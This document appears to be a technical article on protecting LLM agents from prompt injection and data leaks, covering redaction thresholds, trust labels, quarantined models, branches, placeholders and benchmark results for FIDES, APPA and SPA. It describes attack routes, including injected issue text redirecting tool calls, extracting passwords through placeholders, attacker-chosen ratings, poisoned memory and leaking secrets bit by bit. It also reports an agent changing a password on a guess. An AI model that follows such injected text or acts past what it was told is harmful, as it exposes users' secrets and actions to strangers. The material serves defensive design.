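| Setting (recall, false-alarm rate) | Secrets missed | Harmless strings masked | Leak costs $5 | Leak costs $300 | Leak costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 20 | 0 | $100 | $6,000 | $1,000,000 |
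| High threshold (70%, 0.1%) | 6 | 10 | $40 | $1,810 | $300,010 |
| Medium threshold (95%, 1%) | 1 | 100 | $105 | $400 | $50,100 |
| Low threshold (99%, 10%) | 0.2 | 998 | $999 | $1,058 | $10,998 |

The medium threshold works best for the test password, even though only 16% of its masks are correct. Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches five more secrets and adds 90 false alarms, so about 5% of the additional masks are correct, well above the 0.33% needed to justify them. Lowering it again catches 0.8 more secrets and adds about 898 false alarms, so only 0.09% of those additional masks are correct.

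The maintainers don't need precise costs to choose the medium threshold, because it is the cheapest of these settings for any leak that costs between about $18 and $1,120. When a leak does almost no harm, as in the $5 case, medium redaction costs slightly more than no redaction.

A detector saves less when another protection already catches some of the secrets. Suppose the exact search for known secrets catches 15 of the 20. The detector then has only five left to find among nearly as many harmless strings as before, and its precision at the medium threshold falls from 16% to under 5%. The medium threshold now beats the high one only if a leak costs more than about $72, up from $18. Adding a second detector without adjusting its threshold can therefore cost more than it saves.

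The cost of a false alarm also varies by tool. A mask in a long test log rarely matters, but one in a file the agent is about to rewrite can break a program. If a false alarm in such a file costs $50, the harness should mask a string there only when the chance that it is secret exceeds 14% (50 divided by 350). A chokepoint that receives the tool's name and arguments can apply a different threshold to each tool. Regular expressions usually give a yes or no, not a score, so the developer can instead compare each rule's measured precision with the threshold and drop the rules that fall below it.

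Agyemang and colleagues instead choose a method by the highest leak rate an organisation will accept. For a limit of 25%, they recommend redaction alone. For 5%, they add a local model that answers easy requests and rewords the rest. For zero, they keep the request on the local model, use protected hardware, or refuse it. A limit like this suits a contract or law that forbids disclosure regardless of the drawbacks, but it doesn't account for false alarms. Among the settings that meet the limit, the developer should still pick the one that hides the smallest amount of harmless content.

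## Giving the model something more useful than a blank

Labels can block harmless work, just as a redaction rule can hide harmless text. Suppose a maintainer asks the triage agent to rate issue 4127 and then correct a spelling mistake in the project's README file. Reading the issue makes the context untrusted, and `write_file` can't run in an untrusted context. The agent can no longer fix the spelling mistake, even though it has nothing to do with the issue.

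### One read can restrict the rest of the run

Reading more data never lifts the restriction. Kravchenko and colleagues prove this for any rule that requires a minimum level of trust or a permitted audience, because each new item can only make the context's label stricter. Microsoft lists this as a limitation of its Agent Framework. One untrusted issue makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that issue from the context.

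Costa and colleagues measured how enforcing labels affects task completion on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, using GPT-4o and no attacks. Their basic planner is the standard agent loop with one label for the whole context. When the harness enforced the labels, the share of completed tasks fell from 75.0% to 37.0% in the simulated office, from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in the chat application. Enforcement didn't hurt performance on travel tasks, because many of them use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks.

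The easiest fix is to reorganize the work. The triage agent could correct the README before it opens the issue, or the maintainers could start a new run for each issue so that one stranger's text doesn't affect how the agent handles the next issue. Neither change helps when the agent has to act on what the issue says.

### Passing a reference instead of the text

The harness can store a tool result outside the context and give the model only a name for it. The model uses the name as an argument in later calls, and the harness replaces the name with the stored text when it runs the call. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the top three emails sent to a colleague as a chat message:

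```
read_emails(number=3)                           # stored as #read_emails_0
send_message(to=user, message=#read_emails_0)
```

In the ordinary loop, the model reads the emails before it asks to send the message, so an instruction in one of them could change the recipient. With a reference, the model chooses the tool and the recipient before it reads anything a stranger wrote.

The message is still untrusted, so the policy has to check each argument separately. It can require a trusted recipient and accept an untrusted message. Microsoft's sample `write_file` tool instead refuses the call if either the path or the text comes from an untrusted source.

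References suit tasks in which the model moves data without interpreting it. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks and found that 47.5% of the office tasks were of this kind, but only about 19% of the banking and chat tasks and none of the travel tasks.

#### Hiding only the fields that would tighten the label

Storing every result would also hide data that does no harm. FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built, therefore decides field by field:

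1. It compares the field's label with the context's current label.
2. If adding the field would leave the context's label unchanged, the model gets the field as it is.
3. Otherwise, FIDES stores the field with its own label and puts a reference in its place.

The context's label stays the same, and the model can still read any data that wouldn't change that label. In the triage agent, GitHub assigns an issue's number and date, so those fields can stay visible while the title and body become references. If the context is already untrusted, FIDES leaves the title and body visible too, since hiding them would have no benefit.

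The rule can't treat parts of a result differently unless the tool labels them separately. In Microsoft's sample code, `read_issue` returns the title, body and author as one item with one label, so the framework has to hide or show all three. The maintainers could return GitHub's own fields as a separate, trusted item.

Microsoft's framework hides untrusted results from the main model by default. This keeps injected text away from that model and saves tokens on long results, but a second model has to read the hidden results, and the agent works from summaries. Microsoft suggests turning this off when the check before each call gives enough protection, because the agent is then easier to debug.

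### Asking a quarantined model

A quarantined model is a second model, without tools, that reads untrusted content for the main model. If a user wants the three emails summarised before the agent sends them to a colleague, the main model passes the reference to the quarantined model and asks for a summary. The harness stores the summary under a new reference, and the main model sends it without reading it. An email can still contain an instruction to write an empty summary, so the colleague may receive a bad summary, but the email's sender can't change who receives it.

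Some tasks need more than that because the agent's next step depends on what the text says. If the main model read the summary, it would be reading untrusted text again. FIDES can instead limit the quarantined model to a yes/no answer or a choice from a fixed list. The software running the model enforces this with constrained decoding, which allows only valid answers.

The label then records the answer's type as well as its origin. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit from the untrusted text and a choice among four options at most two, while free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore allow an important call after the main model has read a yes/no answer from an untrusted source, but refuse the same call after the model has read a sentence from that source.

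### Rating an issue in two ways

Suppose the maintainers want the triage agent to rate issue 4127 as low, medium, high or critical, and to add the issue's number to a file called `urgent.md` if the rating is high or critical. The model has to know the rating to decide whether to write to the file, so a reference isn't enough.

With a quarantined model, the run would look like this:

```
read_issue(4127)                        # body stored as var_1, untrusted
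ask_quarantined(var_1, "How severe is this bug?",
                low | medium | high | critical)      # stored as var_2
inspect(var_2)                          # the main model reads "high"
write_file("urgent.md", "4127")
```

The main model never reads the issue. When it inspects the rating, the context's label becomes "untrusted, but only a choice among four values", and `write_file` runs if its policy accepts that label. Microsoft's framework labels the quarantined model's output just "untrusted", so a main model that read it would need a maintainer's approval for the write.

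The other way is a disposable branch, a temporary copy of the agent that reads the issue and then disappears. APPA, the system built by Kravchenko and colleagues, creates one on request:

```
start_branch(answer: low | medium | high | critical)
    read_issue(4127)                    # the branch becomes untrusted
    read_issue(4090)                    # an older report that 4127 mentions
    return "high"                       # the harness checks the value
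discard the branch's conversation
write_file("urgent.md", "4127")         # the main agent is still trusted
```

The main agent has to specify the format of the answer before the branch reads anything. APPA accepts yes/no values, numbers within set limits, choices from a closed list, and bounded collections of these, but not free text. Microsoft's quarantined model answers one question and stops, whereas a branch can use tools over several steps, so a branch is the better choice if rating a bug means following links or comparing earlier reports.

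A branch starts with a copy of the main agent's conversation, so it must start with the main agent's label too. If it started with a clean label, an agent that had read a private file could open a branch and publish the contents from there. APPA also cancels pending approvals when a branch starts, so the branch can't use them.

Discarding a branch removes its text but doesn't undo its actions. If an injected instruction causes the branch to post a comment, the comment stays on the public page. The maintainers should therefore remove `post_comment` and the shell from any branch that only needs to return a rating.

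### When the attacker picks the answer

A stranger who can't get free text to the main model can still choose the rating, either by putting an instruction to answer "critical" in the issue or by describing a crash that never happened. Both designs check that the answer is one of the four values, but neither checks that it is true. Kravchenko and colleagues say so, and they leave it to the people who deploy APPA to decide whether to trust answers of a given form. Unless the deployers choose to trust the rating, it stays untrusted and `write_file` refuses the call.

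To make that decision, the maintainers can assume that the attacker always picks the answer and ask what the worst option would do. A false "critical" adds one line to `urgent.md` and wastes a minute of a maintainer's time. If the same rating automatically rolled back the latest release, anyone with a GitHub account could roll it back. The number of bits in the answer is a poor measure of this danger, since a yes/no answer can also decide whether a database gets deleted.

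Kravchenko and colleagues followed this reasoning in one of their benchmark policies, which let an email-sorting agent file messages only as "normal" or "spam". Nothing in an email could therefore get it filed as "important". If the branch flagged an email as deserving more attention, the system recorded the suggestion for later review and took no action.

The information leaked by repeated answers also adds up, just as a series of build restarts could reveal a password one bit at a time. A harness that treats answers from a fixed set of choices as harmless therefore needs to limit how many it releases from one source. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that checking an answer's form does not make it less confidential.

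### Placeholders restored at the tool boundary

Sometimes the agent has to use a value that the model doesn't need to see. To reply to a customer, for example, the email tool needs the customer's address, but the model only has to specify which customer to reply to. The harness can give the model a placeholder and replace it with the real value just before the tool runs.

Strathweb's *PII guardrails for .NET applications* (2026) describes middleware for Microsoft's Agent Framework that encrypts personal details before the model or its provider receives them. In its example, a user asks for an email about order 12345, and the model receives a string of 64 random-looking characters in place of the address. The middleware decrypts the string in the model's reply, so the user sees the address. The middleware looks for an exact match, so it would fail to restore the address if the model dropped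 one character.

The placeholder should be the same every time a value appears, so the model can tell when two messages concern the same person. Encryption doesn't guarantee this, because many schemes add random data that makes the output different each time. The Apache Magpie framework's design for handling mail to a project's security list uses consistent tokens instead. It leaves the person who reported the problem visible, because the security team already knows who wrote, and replaces other people's identifiers with tokens that start with a hash. A mapping on the local machine always gives the same token for the same identifier, and the framework reverses it only when a message goes out.

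Tool results need masking again on the way back. piighost, a library for the LangChain agent framework, does this in a fixed order:

1. The model requests a tool call with placeholders in the arguments.
2. The library replaces the placeholders with the real values.
3. The tool runs and returns its result.
4. The library masks the result before the model reads it.
5. The library restores the real values in the final answer to the user.

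If the harness replaces placeholders with real values for every tool, it can cause the leak that masking was supposed to prevent. A stranger could write an issue telling the triage agent to post the database password's placeholder as a comment, and the harness would replace it with the password. The check before the call therefore has to use the real value's label, and each placeholder needs a list of tools that may receive the real value. The triage agent's harness could restore the password when the agent saves a corrected settings file, so that the placeholder doesn't overwrite it, but never in a call to `post_comment`.

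Placeholders work for values the agent passes on unchanged, such as names, addresses, account numbers and passwords, but not for values the model has to interpret. A consistent placeholder for the `maxTokens` limit, for example, would hide it as completely as a blank.

### Approving one exact call

Sometimes the model has to read private data in full and then do something the label forbids. For example, the triage agent may find a bug's cause in a private file and then need to tell the reporter to upgrade to version 2.4. The harness can ask someone to approve that one comment.

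In APPA, an approval covers the exact call the harness is about to run and works only once. The approval doesn't change the context's label, so the next comment needs its own approval. If a maintainer could declare the whole context public, one click would also release every later comment, including any that an injection requested. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and the policy limits in advance what each may approve.

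Approvals suit rare, important actions. If an agent asks for fifty a day, its users learn to approve them without reading, a risk that Costa et al. and Kravchenko et al. both mention.

For frequent messages, a separate model can decide instead, as in FlowSeal, the defence by Shim and colleagues. The triage agent could then post "thanks for the report" after reading a private file. In tests with eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3% of the sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five prompt-based defences. This approach suits tasks where an occasional leak is tolerable, but a database password needs a stricter rule.

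An agent can choose among these remedies only if it knows which ones are available. When APPA stops a call, it tells the agent which routes the policy allows. Suppose an agent wants to fetch a customer's support ticket and file a public GitHub issue about it. Reading the ticket would limit the conversation's audience to staff, so APPA pauses before the read and offers several routes:

- A trusted function can remove the customer's details from the ticket before the agent reads it.
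- A branch can read the ticket and return only an answer in a fixed form.
- The agent can accept the restriction. It then can't file the public issue, and an email to anyone outside the company needs an approval.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's attacks in 2025. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, which hid untrusted text but let the model open it. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, though this result depends on the complete labels the researchers gave the benchmark.

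With the policies enforced and GPT-4o as the model, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four environments, and the basic planner completed about 42%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage grew from 8 percentage points to 16. But with GPT-4o, FIDES did worse than the basic planner on the travel tasks, where the basic planner's labels blocked almost nothing, completing 41% of them against 73%.

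Hiding data lowers task completion even when no policy blocks anything. With the checks off, FIDES's completion rate was 6.3 points lower than the basic planner's with o1, and 23.7 points lower with GPT-4o. GPT-4o mixed up the names of references and often failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. The o1 figure is therefore a better guide to what a capable model loses, though it comes from only one benchmark.

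An agent can also guess when a field is hidden. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates, but saw only a reference in place of the subject line. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the subject. No policy forbade this, since nothing untrusted had entered the context, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

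The tested version of FIDES left out fixed-choice answers because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them. The evaluation therefore doesn't show how often an attacker could exploit such answers.

Both models date from 2024, and AgentDojo has become a weaker test since then. Kravchenko and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the benchmark's injected instructions in 160 undefended office episodes, or in 60 more that used five families of attack. GPT-4o had followed 31%. A defence tested with GPT-5.6 Luna on this benchmark would score zero successful attacks even if it did nothing. Newer models are not all this resistant. Many attacks on an undefended GPT-5.4 succeeded in AgentCap's tests.

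### What APPA achieved, and the memory path it exposed

Kravchenko and colleagues therefore used two other benchmarks in 2026. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks involving poisoned memory, hijacked goals and stolen data. Bench-Corp, which the team designed to exercise APPA's own mechanisms, has 20 longer office tasks, such as sending a promotion ranking without any demographic details. They ran each benchmark with three models. Half the runs used ordinary prompts, and the other half added instructions that encouraged the agent to take shortcuts and follow commands embedded in data.

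No attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes with APPA's protection on, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. Without enforcement, attacks succeeded in 40% to 69% of the AgentThreatBench episodes that used the encouraging prompts. The 1,320 episodes repeat only 44 different tasks, so they are weaker evidence about new situations than 1,320 different tasks would be.

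To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed one feature at a time and reran Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Version of APPA | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.0% | 0% |
| Without branches | 56.5% | 0% |
| Without remedy plans (the lists of ways to proceed after a refusal) | 35.0% | 0% |

All three versions were equally safe on this test, but the agent couldn't finish most of its work when it received only a bare refusal. A developer who already has a working check may gain more from better refusal messages than from more rules. The results for the complete version came from an earlier run, and the effects of the two features overlap, so the differences between versions don't exactly measure what each feature contributes.

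The comparison with FIDES needs more caution. On Bench-Corp, two configurations based on Microsoft's implementation of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the tasks and let 26% to 35% of the attacks through. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for both and stress that the results apply to those configurations, not to every FIDES policy. Their policies left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as sending a message only once or only after a required step. Kravchenko's contact address is at the company Archestra, so an independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

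The most useful result for a builder came from the memory tasks in AgentThreatBench. One FIDES configuration did not check text passing from the memory store to the user. With ordinary prompts, it completed all 150 memory episodes, while APPA completed 71. Some of APPA's failures were correct answers that lacked the exact phrase required for scoring. With the encouraging prompts, the unchecked path let 103 of 150 memory attacks succeed, and every attack that got past this configuration on the benchmark's main tasks came through memory. A team that compared only completed tasks would have chosen the configuration with the unchecked path.

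### Plans fixed before the agent reads anything

An agent that runs for weeks carries stored data from one request to the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to save an invoice's details and on Tuesday to pay it. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the agent can follow the right steps and still pay the wrong person. If the invoice also contains an instruction, the instruction can take effect on Tuesday, when the model reads the saved text.

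The SPA system calls the planning model once per request, before any tool runs. The model writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, including tool calls, conditions, loops and questions to a quarantined model. A program then traces labels through the plan and rejects it if untrusted data would reach a tool that requires trusted input. If the plan passes, another program carries it out exactly as written.

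Results stay in storage with their labels. When the user makes another request, the planner receives only the format of each stored result and a description, such as "invoice details from Monday's request". The plan can retrieve the value by reference, but the planner never reads it. The triage agent's memory store could work the same way, with the harness generating the descriptions so that they never contain a stranger's words.

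SPA is stricter than FIDES about fixed choices. In SPA, an answer from the quarantined model keeps the low trust level of the text it came from, and every step that depends on the answer gets that level too. SPA would reject the plan to add issue 4127 to `urgent.md` before any step ran, because a stranger's issue would determine whether the write happens.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on their own version of it, which splits each task into two to five separate requests:

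| Benchmark | Label checks | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo in several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo in several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all the attacks before any label check ran. The checks removed most of the few that remained, but they also lowered task completion by 24 points on the original benchmark and 27 on the longer version. The remaining 0.2% seems to be two travel runs that the benchmark scored as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

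The large loss comes partly from SPA's rule that every argument of a tool must be equally trusted. An agent that could put untrusted text in the body of a message, but not in the recipient field, would lose less. For future work, Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each argument and allowing narrow, explicit upgrades of trust.

Hiding the stored values lowered task completion much less than checking labels did. Switching off the checks and letting later planners read the stored values directly raised the completion rate only from 62.5% to 65.9%, while the attack rate doubled from 0.3% to 0.6%. Completion rose by 25 points on banking tasks but fell by 20 on travel tasks. The attack used in the test rarely plants instructions that take effect in a later request, so the test probably understates the danger of letting an agent read values it stored earlier.
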